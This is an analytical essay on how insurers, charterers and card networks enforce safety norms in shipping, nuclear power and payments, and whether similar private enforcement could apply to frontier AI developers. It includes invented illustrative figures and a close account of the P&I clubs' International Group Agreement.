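# When insurers, buyers and payment networks can enforce safety norms on an industry, and whether they could do so for frontier AI

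## How insurers, buyers and payment networks came to enforce safety rules

Private enforcement means making firms follow a safety norm by setting terms, changing prices or refusing to do business with them. The enforcers are counterparties, which are firms on the other side of a contract, such as insurers, customers, suppliers or payment networks. An insurer can charge a careless factory more or refuse to cover it, and an oil company can turn down an unsafe ship and hire another. Neither has legal power to punish, but both have leverage, which is the loss a counterparty can impose on a firm by refusing its business or changing the price.

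Insurers have shaped safety standards for well over a century. US fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments still adopt the association's safety codes, partly because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces them and set premiums accordingly. In 1959, car insurers began funding an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design. Both cases come from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

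### How it differs from public regulation and self-regulation

A public regulator has statutory authority over every firm in its jurisdiction and can fine a firm or take away its licence. It does not trade with the firms it oversees and loses no money when it misjudges one of them, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claim. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue stress this difference in their case for insurers, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published in condensed form. They argue that government regulators have, on average, no better information than anyone else and are not paid for performance.

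That same stake narrows what an insurer cares about. CSIS concedes that insurers answer to no electorate and need weigh little beyond their own losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that liability insurers can discipline conduct only as far as liability law reaches: if victims have no right to sue, the insurer has no claim to prevent. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.)

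In self-regulation, the firms in an industry write their own rules, individually or through an association. A firm that breaks them may hear complaints from its peers, but no outside party loses money or refuses to do business with it. Enforcement by a mutual insurer resembles self-regulation because the firms it insures own it. Shipowners, for instance, sit on the boards of the mutuals that cover their liabilities. But members also share the mutual's losses, so each pays when another has an accident and has a financial reason to keep reckless owners out.

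Private enforcement can still involve the state. A government may require firms to buy insurance but let insurers decide which firms to cover and on what terms.

### Why an insurer polices its customers

Insurers have to manage moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A warehouse owner with full fire cover, for example, has less reason to pay for sprinklers. After an 1836 court case showed that a single collision claim could bankrupt a shipowner, English marine insurers agreed to cover three-quarters of an owner's collision liability. They left the last quarter with the owner, presumably to encourage careful sailing, according to *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a guide from the Norwegian marine insurer Gard.

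Besides leaving part of the loss with the customer, insurers base each customer's premium on that customer's record, monitor behaviour, make cover conditional on particular safety practices, and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven categories of such activity, including funding research and dealing with public regulators.

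People disagree about whether all this makes up for moral hazard. Trout calls the favourable outcome a net regulatory effect, in which insured firms cause less harm than they would under liability law, market pressure and self-interest alone, because the insurer's efforts more than replace the care that firms stop taking once they are covered. Both sides accept that this sometimes happens, but critics can point to insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to escape liability.

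A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. For example, a company whose only asset is one tanker cannot pay for a ruined coastline once the tanker has sunk, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend on safety. Insurance premiums can restore some of that incentive, because the firm pays for the expected cost of an accident over the years before one happens. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance unless someone requires it to.

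An outside option is the business a firm can get elsewhere if one counterparty refuses it. When underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, turned down a badly kept ship, its owner could often still insure it with a hull club, a local mutual that covered physical damage to ships. Lloyd's insured the better owners, leaving the rest to the hull clubs. Because owners had this alternative, a refusal at Lloyd's did less to improve their ships.

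### Four arrangements and what prompted them

The US nuclear industry has two main insurers, and both owe their position partly to law. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It capped what a reactor owner could owe the public after an accident, and in return required the owner to carry liability cover. Insurance companies had formed a pool the year before to share this new risk. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, began with policies of at most $60 million and today writes up to $500 million. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worried that an owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site, began to require property insurance as well. That requirement now stands at $1.06 billion or more per site. NRC's *Backgrounder on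 Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* names only one seller of this cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities founded in 1980. Operators had already started another mutual in 1973 to compete with commercial insurers, according to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*. NEIL also sells American Nuclear Insurers a significant amount of reinsurance, which covers insurers against their own large losses. The norm these insurers enforce is careful operation, as their engineers judge it. A plant that falls short may pay more for its insurance, and one that lost its cover would be in breach of federal requirements.

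Protection and indemnity clubs, or P and I clubs, are mutuals that insure shipowners against liability to others. They arose because Parliament created liabilities that nobody would insure. An Act of 1846 let the families of people killed through improper navigation sue the shipowner, and another of 1847 let harbour authorities recover the cost of damaged installations. Shipowners' Club's *Our history* explains that neither the underwriters nor the hull clubs covered such claims. Lloyd's considered third-party liability too volatile, according to West P&I's *History of the Club*, so from 1855 shipowners began to insure one another. The first club also covered the quarter of collision liability that hull insurers had deliberately left with the owner, so its members needed another way to keep each other careful. Clubs covered cargo claims from 1874, after the owners of the ship Westenhope had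 to pay in full for the cargo that sank with it. Members hold each other roughly to their own ordinary practice. Gard describes them as ready to share the routine risks of shipping, but not losses from practices that most of them consider unwise. A club can refuse to pay for such a loss, or refuse to insure the ship. Refusing to insure a tanker is a severe penalty, because nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers without this insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off P and I cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, for reasons unrelated to safety, and Iran's oil exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts.

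In the tanker trade, customers enforce safety standards. Charterers, most importantly the oil companies, vet ships by using inspections and records to decide whether they are acceptable for hire. Their concern dates from 1967, when the Torrey Canyon, one of the first supertankers, ran aground off south-west England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, more than any ship before it. At the time, anyone seeking compensation generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History* by ITOPF, a body that grew out of tanker owners' response to the spill. In 1970 oil companies founded the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), which now has more than 110 members. More spills, very high pollution claims and stricter laws followed in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1993 OCIMF opened SIRE, a shared database of tanker inspections, because its members all wanted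 to judge the quality of a ship and its crew before chartering it, according to *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*. OCIMF itself rejects no ships, and OCIMF (2014) was emphatic that it stays out of vetting and all other commercial matters. Each oil company decides for itself whether to hire a ship, and the owner loses the charter if the ship fails vetting.

The card networks came last. Visa and Mastercard each launched a security programme in 2001, and O'Reilly's *PCI DSS* describes the burden on merchants and service providers that had to satisfy several programmes at once. Payment fraud was rising, and in December 2004 the networks introduced a common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which according to Worldpay, a payments company, applied to every merchant that accepted credit cards. Visa's *Security Standards* lists the rulebook's twelve basic requirements, starting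 with maintaining a firewall and replacing the default passwords that come with equipment. Five networks set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard, but each network still runs its own compliance programme. A network usually deals with a merchant through an acquirer, the bank that connects the merchant to the network and is accountable to the network for that merchant. The acquirer can pass penalties on to a merchant that breaks the standard, and in the last resort the merchant loses the ability to take cards.

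Governments were more involved in some of these arrangements than in others. Congress all but created the demand for nuclear liability insurance. Shipowners formed clubs to cover liabilities that Parliament had created, but Parliament did not tell them to. Oil companies began to organise while the law on spills was still weak, pushed as much by public anger as by the courts. The card standard rests mainly on contracts. A legal mandate can therefore help private enforcement, but does not seem essential.

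### Four conditions, as a hypothesis

The four industries have enough in common to suggest when counterparties can enforce a safety norm:

1. A few insurers or buyers control most of the business, so a firm that one of them refuses has nowhere good to go.
2. Someone outside the firm can check whether it complies.
3. The counterparty loses money when the firm causes harm.
4. Firms believe that the counterparty really will refuse them if they break the norm.

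This hypothesis still needs testing, and the evidence for it is biased because all four industries are ones where private enforcement visibly took hold. Apparent successes alone cannot establish that each of the four conditions is necessary, or that together they are sufficient. One condition might also substitute for another. For example, a counterparty with a great deal at stake may enforce a norm despite having many competitors.

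Cases outside the set are useful for that reason. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and a CSIS paper argues that it did so without developing the verification underwriters needed to reduce risk as well as price it. If that is right, a large, well-established market can still fail the second condition. But the same paper credits cyber underwriters with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, so even this case can be read in more than one way.

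### Frontier AI developers and their counterparties

Frontier AI developers train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also compete at or near this level, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish strong models that anyone can download. Google and Meta have large, profitable businesses outside AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on investors.

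Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the filing has made its contracts unusually visible. About 80 per cent of the $16.28 billion in revenue it earned in the first half of the year came from enterprises that pay according to use, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic has been offering discounts to those that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed customers accounted for 12 per cent each, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. Governments are potential customers too, and the Pentagon was among the risks that the company described to investors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human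 extinction*. Individual subscribers make up a smaller share of the business, and their payments involve the card networks.

AI developers also have insurers. Trout lists the policies most likely to respond when an AI product causes harm as errors and omissions (for faulty technical work), general liability (for injury and property damage) and, less often, cyber insurance. Large customers usually require general liability and cyber cover before they sign a contract, so a developer's relations with its insurers affect its sales. The cover is small compared with the claims developers already face. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurance did not cover the whole settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also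 told investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover, and that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

The largest contracts are with suppliers. Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and most of Anthropic's run in other companies' data centres. Kahn put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at $475 billion or more, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic owes much of this money however little computing it uses. 程 points out that Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and rivals are largely the same firms. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it, resells its models and trains competing ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)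 also shows a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

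## When it pays a firm to comply and a counterparty to enforce

Private enforcement depends on two decisions. A firm decides whether following a norm costs less than the business it risks losing by breaking it, and a counterparty decides whether enforcing the norm is worth the expense. Writing each decision as an inequality makes it easier to see how the four conditions affect it. All figures below for tanker owners, AI developers and their insurers are invented.

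### The firm's decision

A firm that cares only about money complies when

C < d × s × (1 − r) × V

- C is the yearly cost of following the norm, minus whatever the firm saves by having fewer accidents.
- d is the chance that the counterparty detects a breach.
- s is the chance that the counterparty acts on a breach it has detected, by refusing the firm's business.
- r is the share of that business the firm could replace elsewhere, so 1 − r is the share it would lose.
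- V is the yearly value of the business to the firm, in profit.

The right-hand side is the loss a firm should expect if it breaks the norm. Suppose a tanker owner would have to spend $1 million a year to meet the oil companies' standards. The companies would detect a breach with probability 0.9 and then refuse the ship with probability 0.9. Their business is worth $5 million to the owner, who could replace a fifth of it. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $3.24 million, so the owner complies. Even if the chance of refusal dropped to 0.3, complying would be slightly cheaper.

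Suppose an AI developer faces a norm that costs $500 million a year to follow. Its customers and insurers would detect a breach with probability 0.3 and, if they detected one, act on it with probability 0.2. The developer could replace 70 per cent of the $2 billion at stake, so its expected loss from a breach is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × $2 billion, or $36 million. That is less than a tenth of the cost of complying, so the developer breaks the norm.

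Because the terms multiply, raising one of them does little while the others stay low. If outsiders could detect the developer's breaches as reliably as the tanker owner's, the developer's expected loss would rise only to $108 million. If they were also as willing to act, it would reach $486 million, still just short of the cost of complying. If the developer also had as few alternatives as the tanker owner, its expected loss would reach about $1.3 billion, and it would comply. One very high term can make up for low ones, but with the original probabilities, the business at stake would need to be worth about $28 billion.

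Insurers often change the premium instead of refusing cover, and the firm then compares the cost of a precaution with the premium it saves. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 7 per cent, reducing expected harm by $3,000. If the insurer can see whether a fully covered customer has taken the precaution, it lowers the premium by $3,000 for those who have, so the customer spends the $1,000. Otherwise the customer pays a $10,000 premium either way and has no reason to take the precaution.

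Partial cover can solve the problem in the second case. A customer with only $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000 of the loss, so cutting the risk by three percentage points is worth $1,200 to them, just enough to justify the precaution. The insurer can predict that the customer will take it, and so charges $4,200, or 7 per cent of $60,000. But the customer still carries a good deal of risk, and some customers would rather pay for more cover and take less care.

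Partial cover does not help with a judgment-proof firm. The same precaution is worth only $600 to someone with assets of $20,000, because the rest of the loss would fall on the victim. A government could require full insurance, which Shavell shows produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe it. If they cannot, a fully covered customer in his simplest model takes no care at all, and banning liability insurance might prevent more accidents than requiring it. Even then, compulsory cover can discourage firms from doing too much of a dangerous activity, because premiums can still rise with the number of miles driven or barrels shipped.

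### The counterparty's decision

A counterparty enforces a norm when

Δp × L × k > M + F

Here Δp is how much enforcement lowers the yearly probability of an accident, L is the total loss from an accident, and k is the share of that loss the counterparty would bear. M is the cost of monitoring, and F is the profit the counterparty gives up by turning business away.

If monitoring an AI developer cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $10 million a year to whoever bears the loss. A sole insurer covering all of it would spend up to $10 million a year on monitoring, including the value of any business it gave up. An insurer with a 5 per cent share would spend at most $500,000, although its monitoring would prevent as much harm. Twenty such insurers could split the bill for one inspector, but each would prefer the others to pay.

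Even an insurer with no competitors can bear only a small share of a loss. If its policy pays at most $500 million, it bears only 5 per cent of a $10 billion accident.

The two decisions also depend on each other. Suppose the insurer with the 5 per cent share earns $2 million a year from the developer. It would lose more by refusing the developer than it could save by preventing accidents, so s is low, and a developer that knows this has little reason to comply. If the developer ignores the norm anyway, monitoring prevents no accidents and the insurer has no reason to pay for it. Weak enforcement can therefore persist even when both sides behave sensibly. Strong enforcement can persist too, because firms that expect refusal comply, so the counterparty seldom has to give up business.

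| Condition | Effect on the firm's decision | Effect on the counterparty's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Few insurers or buyers | Lowers r, because the firm has fewer alternatives | Can raise k, and lowers F if firms comply instead of leaving |
| Compliance that outsiders can check | Raises d | Lowers M and usually raises Δp |
| Shared exposure to loss | Raises s indirectly, by giving the counterparty a reason to act | Raises k |
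| Exclusion that firms believe in | Raises s as the firm estimates it | Raises Δp, because firms change their behaviour |

Insurers can monitor customers without constantly inspecting them. They often accept what customers write in their applications and investigate only those who later make a claim, according to the Cato Institute article. An insurer that finds a material falsehood can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This makes lying risky and costs much less than checking everyone. It should work less well on a judgment-proof firm, which loses little if its insurer refuses a claim, because the firm could never have paid the claim itself.

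An insurer can also protect itself by withdrawing cover or adding a policy exclusion. Either step eliminates its share of the loss without changing the chance of an accident.

### Do insurers reduce risk or only limit the damage they do?

Scholars disagree about how often insurers find it worthwhile to make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, are optimistic, largely because insurers compete. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut its premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also saves money on every accident its customer avoids.

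They think insurers also know more than their customers about how well precautions work. A factory owner knows whether the building has sprinklers but may have little idea how much they reduce the risk of a serious fire, which an insurer can estimate from thousands of claims. The insurer can then price the precaution and let each customer choose, whereas a regulator usually has to require it of everyone or no one. In the version published by the Cato Institute, they give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so individual owners buy too few. An insurer that covers many of those cars bears a larger share of the loss than any one driver does, so it gains from the wider deterrence. Insurers often give discounts of 20 per cent to owners who install Lojack.

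Trout reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the following year, or the factory might decide that it no longer needs insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles, the part of a loss that a customer must pay, as a way of controlling moral hazard, because they see a deductible as simply an absence of insurance. Trout thinks they have a point but answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

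Part of the disagreement is about what to compare insurers with. Ben-Shahar and Logue mostly compare them with government regulators and courts, while Trout and the critics he answers compare them with having no insurance. An insurer could do better than an underfunded regulator and still leave an industry no safer than it would be without insurance. Evidence that insurers inspect more often than the government does would therefore support the optimists without answering their critics.

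The critics also have a point that insurers aim to reduce what they pay. Lawsuits add to that bill as well as accidents, and hiring a lawyer is sometimes cheaper than preventing an accident. After a cyberattack, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that this lowers the risk of liability while raising the risk of harm. He favours liability that doesn't require proof of fault, which leaves lawyers less to argue about and makes preventing accidents a better use of the insurer's money.

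### Trout's two steps

Trout tries to settle the argument case by case. He first asks what already stops firms from taking enough care, because if they took exactly the right amount, insurance could only make things worse. He then asks whether insurers would correct the problem in practice.

The net regulatory effect of insurance is the harm the insurer prevents minus the harm moral hazard adds. In an example that again uses invented numbers, an uninsured firm causes $10 million of expected harm a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and expected harm rises to $13 million. If inspections then prevent $5 million of harm, the total falls to $8 million and the net regulatory effect is $2 million. If they prevent only $1 million, the total is $12 million and the public would have been better off had the firm stayed uninsured.

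Being judgment-proof is the best-known reason why a firm takes too little care, but Trout lists several others. A firm may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. It may neglect safety research because rivals would share the benefits, or its managers may be overconfident. Financial trouble can also reduce or increase care, depending on its cause. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a firm whose main risk of failure is low profits takes even less care than its limited assets alone would explain. If the main risk is a ruinous liability claim, the firm may take more care than is efficient.

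Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps much with financial distress, and would rather require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that such a rule could push struggling firms closer to bankruptcy. He adds that their analysis assumes insurers can only adjust premiums, when insurers can also enforce safety codes or refuse cover. Still, he expects insurers to raise only the minimum standard of care. An insurer has little reason to reward a firm for being much safer than the courts demand, even if the firm could improve cheaply.

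How much insurers can add also depends on who is harmed. Customers hurt by a product can stop buying it, so a careless manufacturer already loses some sales, but people living near a chemical plant can't put that pressure on its owner. Trout therefore sees the most scope for insurers in rare, very large accidents that injure outsiders.

Whether insurers take up that opportunity depends partly on the customer's size. Inspecting one large company costs less than inspecting a thousand small ones with the same total cover, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate attention. How soon claims follow the harm also matters. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the costly lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers had done.

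Insurers usually prefer to sell a little cover for a new kind of risk and learn from the claims how to price it. They cannot do this safely when a single claim might ruin them, so they tend either to stay out of the market or to study closely how an accident could happen. Specialist insurers and mutuals generally invest more in prevention than other insurers, and Trout reports that even the sceptics accept this about specialists.

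A monopoly insurer has more reason to pay for safety research because no rival can profit from it. But courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could also keep its claims down by preventing ordinary practice across the industry from improving. Trout presents this as a theoretical danger and expects that in practice much would depend on how large and unpredictable the losses were.

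His framework ranks situations but does not estimate the size of any correction, and he relies mostly on economic theory for the first step. Applying the framework to AI developers, he concludes that insurers could do a great deal of good, partly because competition weakens the developers' own incentives, but that they probably will not unless the government requires the right kind of cover.

### Gatekeepers other than insurers

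A broader theory, gatekeeper liability, covers oil companies and card networks, which police firms they do not insure. It was developed mainly for the lawyers, accountants and banks that help companies do business. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant, for example, can refuse to sign false accounts. The law makes an accountant who signs them bear part of the loss, much as a card network's contract does with an acquirer.

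Gatekeeping works only if the wrongdoer needs the gatekeeper's cooperation and can't get it from someone less scrupulous; in other words, r must be low. The gatekeeper must also be able to discover the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers would want to act as gatekeepers against abusive lawsuits, and whether clients would let them. A client who can easily change lawyers can choose one who asks fewer questions.

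A gatekeeper may prefer not to intervene even when it can. Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend on their clients for income and may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. Monitoring can also create legal risk. A bank that suspects fraud while selling a client's shares may have to investigate more thoroughly than one that noticed nothing, or face liability. Courts can also hold insurers liable for safety services they have undertaken to provide.

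Tuch supports a proposal to have gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity, but he sees a difficulty in deciding how broad the immunity should be. Broad immunity would let a bank file a report and stop investigating, while narrow immunity would make reporting one more burden. He also sets a demanding test for gatekeeper liability in general. Adding it must deter wrongdoing more cheaply than other arrangements, including penalties on the wrongdoers alone.

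Having several gatekeepers does not necessarily help. If three insurers each had a 0.3 chance of noticing a breach and checked independently, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about 0.66. But if each assumed the others were checking, the chance could be far lower. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on securities fraud, extends the theory to allow for such interdependence and suggests reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

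### Reputation, repeated dealing and error

Neither inequality includes reputation. When one oil company rejects a tanker, others may hear of it and become wary, so the owner could lose more business than the first company ever provided. The counterparty's reputation matters too, because an insurer that refuses one careless customer loses the profit from that customer but may convince many others that it is serious about enforcement. Counting only the lost profit makes enforcement look less attractive than it is.

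Repeated dealing further increases the expected loss, since a firm may lose many years of business for a single breach. For the AI developer in the example, losing ten years of business would bring the expected loss to $360 million, even without discounting the later years. That is still less than the $500 million it saves by breaking the norm for one year.

Long relationships can also make a counterparty lenient. *Intermediaries Revisited* cites repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established certifiers, and the credit rating agencies' failure to assess risks properly before the 2008 financial crisis. It contrasts these with the theoretical prediction that certifiers that depend on their reputation should remain honest. A reputation for strictness is valuable to the people who rely on a certificate, but the firms that need the certificate may prefer a certifier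 known to be easy.

The other important omission is error. Suppose a counterparty wrongly refuses a compliant firm with probability e. Complying then reduces the chance of refusal only from d × s to e, and the firm complies when C < (d × s − e) × (1 − r) × V. If e is 0.05, the tanker owner's expected benefit from complying falls from $3.24 million to $3.04 million, and the AI developer's falls from $36 million to $6 million. Errors remove a larger share of the benefit where enforcement is weak, because a compliant firm is then almost as likely to be refused as a non-compliant one.

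Errors in judging compliance can also make firms too cautious. Shavell notes that when courts sometimes find careful people negligent, people take excessive precautions to reduce the chance of a mistaken verdict, as doctors do when they practise defensive medicine. A shipowner worried that a safe ship will be rejected might similarly spend money on whatever inspectors notice first, whether or not it makes the ship safer.

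## Few insurers or buyers, and no easy way round them

Twelve protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to UK P&I Club, which is one of them. All twelve belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, through which they share their largest claims. A shipowner turned away by one club can apply to the other eleven, but if all twelve refuse, the owner must find one of the few insurers outside the Group or sail without cover.

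The Group's market share is a poor guide to the power of any one club, because the clubs compete with each other for members. In the late 1990s the Group had 19 clubs and 89 per cent of world tonnage, but the largest club had only 16.3 per cent and the smallest less than 1 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999).

Suppose a club charges a shipowner $400,000 a year, then raises the premium to $600,000 after two groundings caused by poor training. (These figures are invented.) If another club quotes $450,000, the first club must cut its price or lose the member. Even though only a dozen firms sell this insurance, the owner can switch and pay just $50,000 a year more than before the groundings.

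Sharing claims makes this problem worse. The European Commission pointed out that clubs in a claim-sharing arrangement sell the same cover for large claims, backed by the same money. If one club charged less for this cover, customers would have no reason to stay with the others, and the others would have no reason to keep sharing its claims.

### How the clubs limit undercutting

The clubs' answer is a contract, currently the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023). Its preamble gives two reasons for limiting price competition. In a mutual, the other members must make up whatever one member underpays. Liability claims also take years to settle, so the club that has insured an owner for several years is best placed to estimate the risk. The preamble does not mention safety, and any effect on safety is a by-product.

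Under the Agreement, the shipowner's present insurer is the Holding Club and the insurer hoping to replace it is the New Club. Before quoting a premium, the New Club must ask the Holding Club for the owner's record, meaning everything that might affect an underwriter's view of the risk. The Holding Club has five working days to supply it once the owner consents. If the owner refuses consent, the New Club may not insure the ship, so an owner cannot leave a bad record behind by changing clubs.

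The premium the New Club may charge depends on when the owner commits to moving. The clubs' policy year starts on 20 February. If the owner and the New Club sign a binding agreement by noon on the previous 30 September, the New Club may charge any premium that is not "unreasonably low". If they sign later, the New Club faces a penalty for charging less than the Holding Club's Rate.

Clause 3.9 defines this rate as the premium that the Holding Club states when the New Club asks what it would charge on the same terms. The terms have to match because a New Club could otherwise disguise a discount, for example by offering a smaller deductible at the same price. If the Holding Club later lowers its quotation, it must tell the New Club immediately. The lowest quotation is then the test of whether the New Club has undercut it, but the original one is generally the test of whether the Holding Club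 was asking too much, so a Holding Club can't escape criticism for an excessive quotation by reducing it later. Under clause 3.10, if several clubs already insure the ship, the lowest of their rates counts.

In the example, the Holding Club's Rate is $600,000, and a New Club that charged $450,000 would lose most of the benefits of pooling for that ship for two years. A club normally pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, according to West P&I, but the penalised club would be responsible for the first $150 million unless the clubs had set a different figure. Few clubs would take that risk to win one member. The Agreement also counts any financial inducement as part of the price, so a club can't get round the rule by adding free insurance of another kind.

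An owner who thinks the Holding Club's Rate is too high can appeal to a committee of three. In a dispute between clubs, each side picks one member from a list of people who work for other clubs, and those two choose a third from a list of independent experts. If the committee finds the rate unreasonably high, the New Club may charge less.

The restriction on price normally lasts only a year, and it doesn't apply if the Holding Club refuses to quote for a ship. The New Club may then charge less than any rate the Holding Club might have set. Other clubs may therefore accept a ship that one club has refused, although they must look at the owner's record first. The Agreement is better at stopping careless owners from escaping higher premiums than at keeping them out of the Group.

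Leaving a club can also be expensive. Departing owners still owe their share of unsettled claims from their years as members. They can give a bank guarantee for this debt or settle it with a single payment, called a release call. The European Commission acknowledged that a large release call could discourage owners from moving, but accepted the system because owners could otherwise leave just before a big bill arrived.

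### The objection from competition law

Competition authorities tend to suspect a cartel when firms with nine-tenths of a market agree not to undercut each other. In 1983, Greek shipowners' organisations complained about the clubs' agreement, which European Voice (1998), a Brussels newspaper, called a "no-poaching" agreement. In 1985, the European Commission exempted it from European competition rules for ten years, after the clubs agreed to let owners negotiate lower premiums before 30 September.

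That concession achieved very little. By 1999 only one move between clubs had successfully used the September procedure. The European Commission said this was because September was too early to set an accurate premium for the following February, and because the penalty for quoting too low was extremely severe.

The Commission nevertheless renewed the exemption in 1999, largely because brokers and reinsurers told it that the amount of reinsurance an insurer could obtain depended on its share of world tonnage. They said an insurer with 30 per cent could obtain reinsurance for claims of up to $1.5 billion, and one with 45 per cent for claims of up to $2 billion. Cover above $3 billion required more than half of the world's tonnage. The clubs were offering $4.25 billion, and since two insurers cannot both have more than half the market, only one supplier could offer such cover. On this reasoning,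 the clubs' claim-sharing did not restrict competition, because they could not have offered that much cover separately.

This argument justified limits on undercutting for the claims that clubs shared, but the Agreement also covered claims that each club paid by itself. Those made up 99 per cent of claims by number and 82 per cent by value. The Commission found that restricting the part of the premium that covered them went further than claim-sharing required and noticeably reduced competition. It allowed the restriction anyway because clubs set one premium for the whole risk, so a club free to compete on small claims could have disguised a discount on large ones.

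The clubs had to make concessions. They cut the minimum cover they jointly offered from $18 billion to $4.25 billion, because the Commission thought many owners would rather buy less. They also stopped applying the price restriction to administrative costs and agreed to publish those costs, so that owners could compare the clubs' efficiency.

The exemption expired in 2009, and the Commission opened a new investigation the next year. Maritime Professional's *UK Commission Formal Probe into Marine Insurance* (2010) reported that the Commission feared the rules harmed shipowners as well as insurers outside the Group. Insurance Times' *A finding that P&I clubs flouted anti-trust provisions* explained that the Group could not rely on the general exemption for insurance agreements, because its market share was far above the ceilings of 20 to 25 per cent. The Commission closed the case in August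 2012. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012), evidence from shipowners, brokers and commercial insurers was too inconclusive to confirm its concerns. That is weaker than a finding that the rules are lawful, and other insurers that copied them could not count on the same outcome.

### Certificates that tankers need in order to trade

Going without liability insurance would be a simpler way round the clubs, but international law largely prevents tanker owners from doing so. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which replaced a treaty drawn up after the Torrey Canyon spill, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee. A government checks the cover and issues a certificate that the ship must carry. Countries that have joined the convention must stop their own tankers from trading without a certificate.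 They must also require cover from foreign tankers that use their ports, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country that has not joined. A 2001 convention on spills of ships' fuel extended compulsory cover to other large ships, such as container vessels.

Neither convention requires owners to use a club in the International Group. A bank guarantee or a policy from another insurer is enough if the government accepts it. But an official who issues a certificate has to judge whether the insurer could pay for a major spill, and a club in the Group is easy to accept. The International Group of P&I Clubs notes that guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recognise its pooling system. An owner with an unfamiliar insurer may have to persuade officials in several countries that the policy is sound. Even so, more and more ageing ships are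 sailing without the Group's cover, according to Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026), a broker's review of the market.

### Nuclear plants, tankers and card payments

| Industry | Who can refuse a firm | Position in the market | Why the firm needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Twelve P and I clubs | About 90% of ocean-going tonnage | Conventions require insurance, and very large cover requires a pool |
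| US nuclear power | NEIL | Nearly all property insurance for reactor sites | Property cover is a licence condition |
| Tankers | Major oil companies | Charter or receive much of the world's oil cargo | They provide or control the cargo and many terminals |
| Card payments | Visa and Mastercard | The two dominant networks in most Western countries | Customers expect to pay by card |

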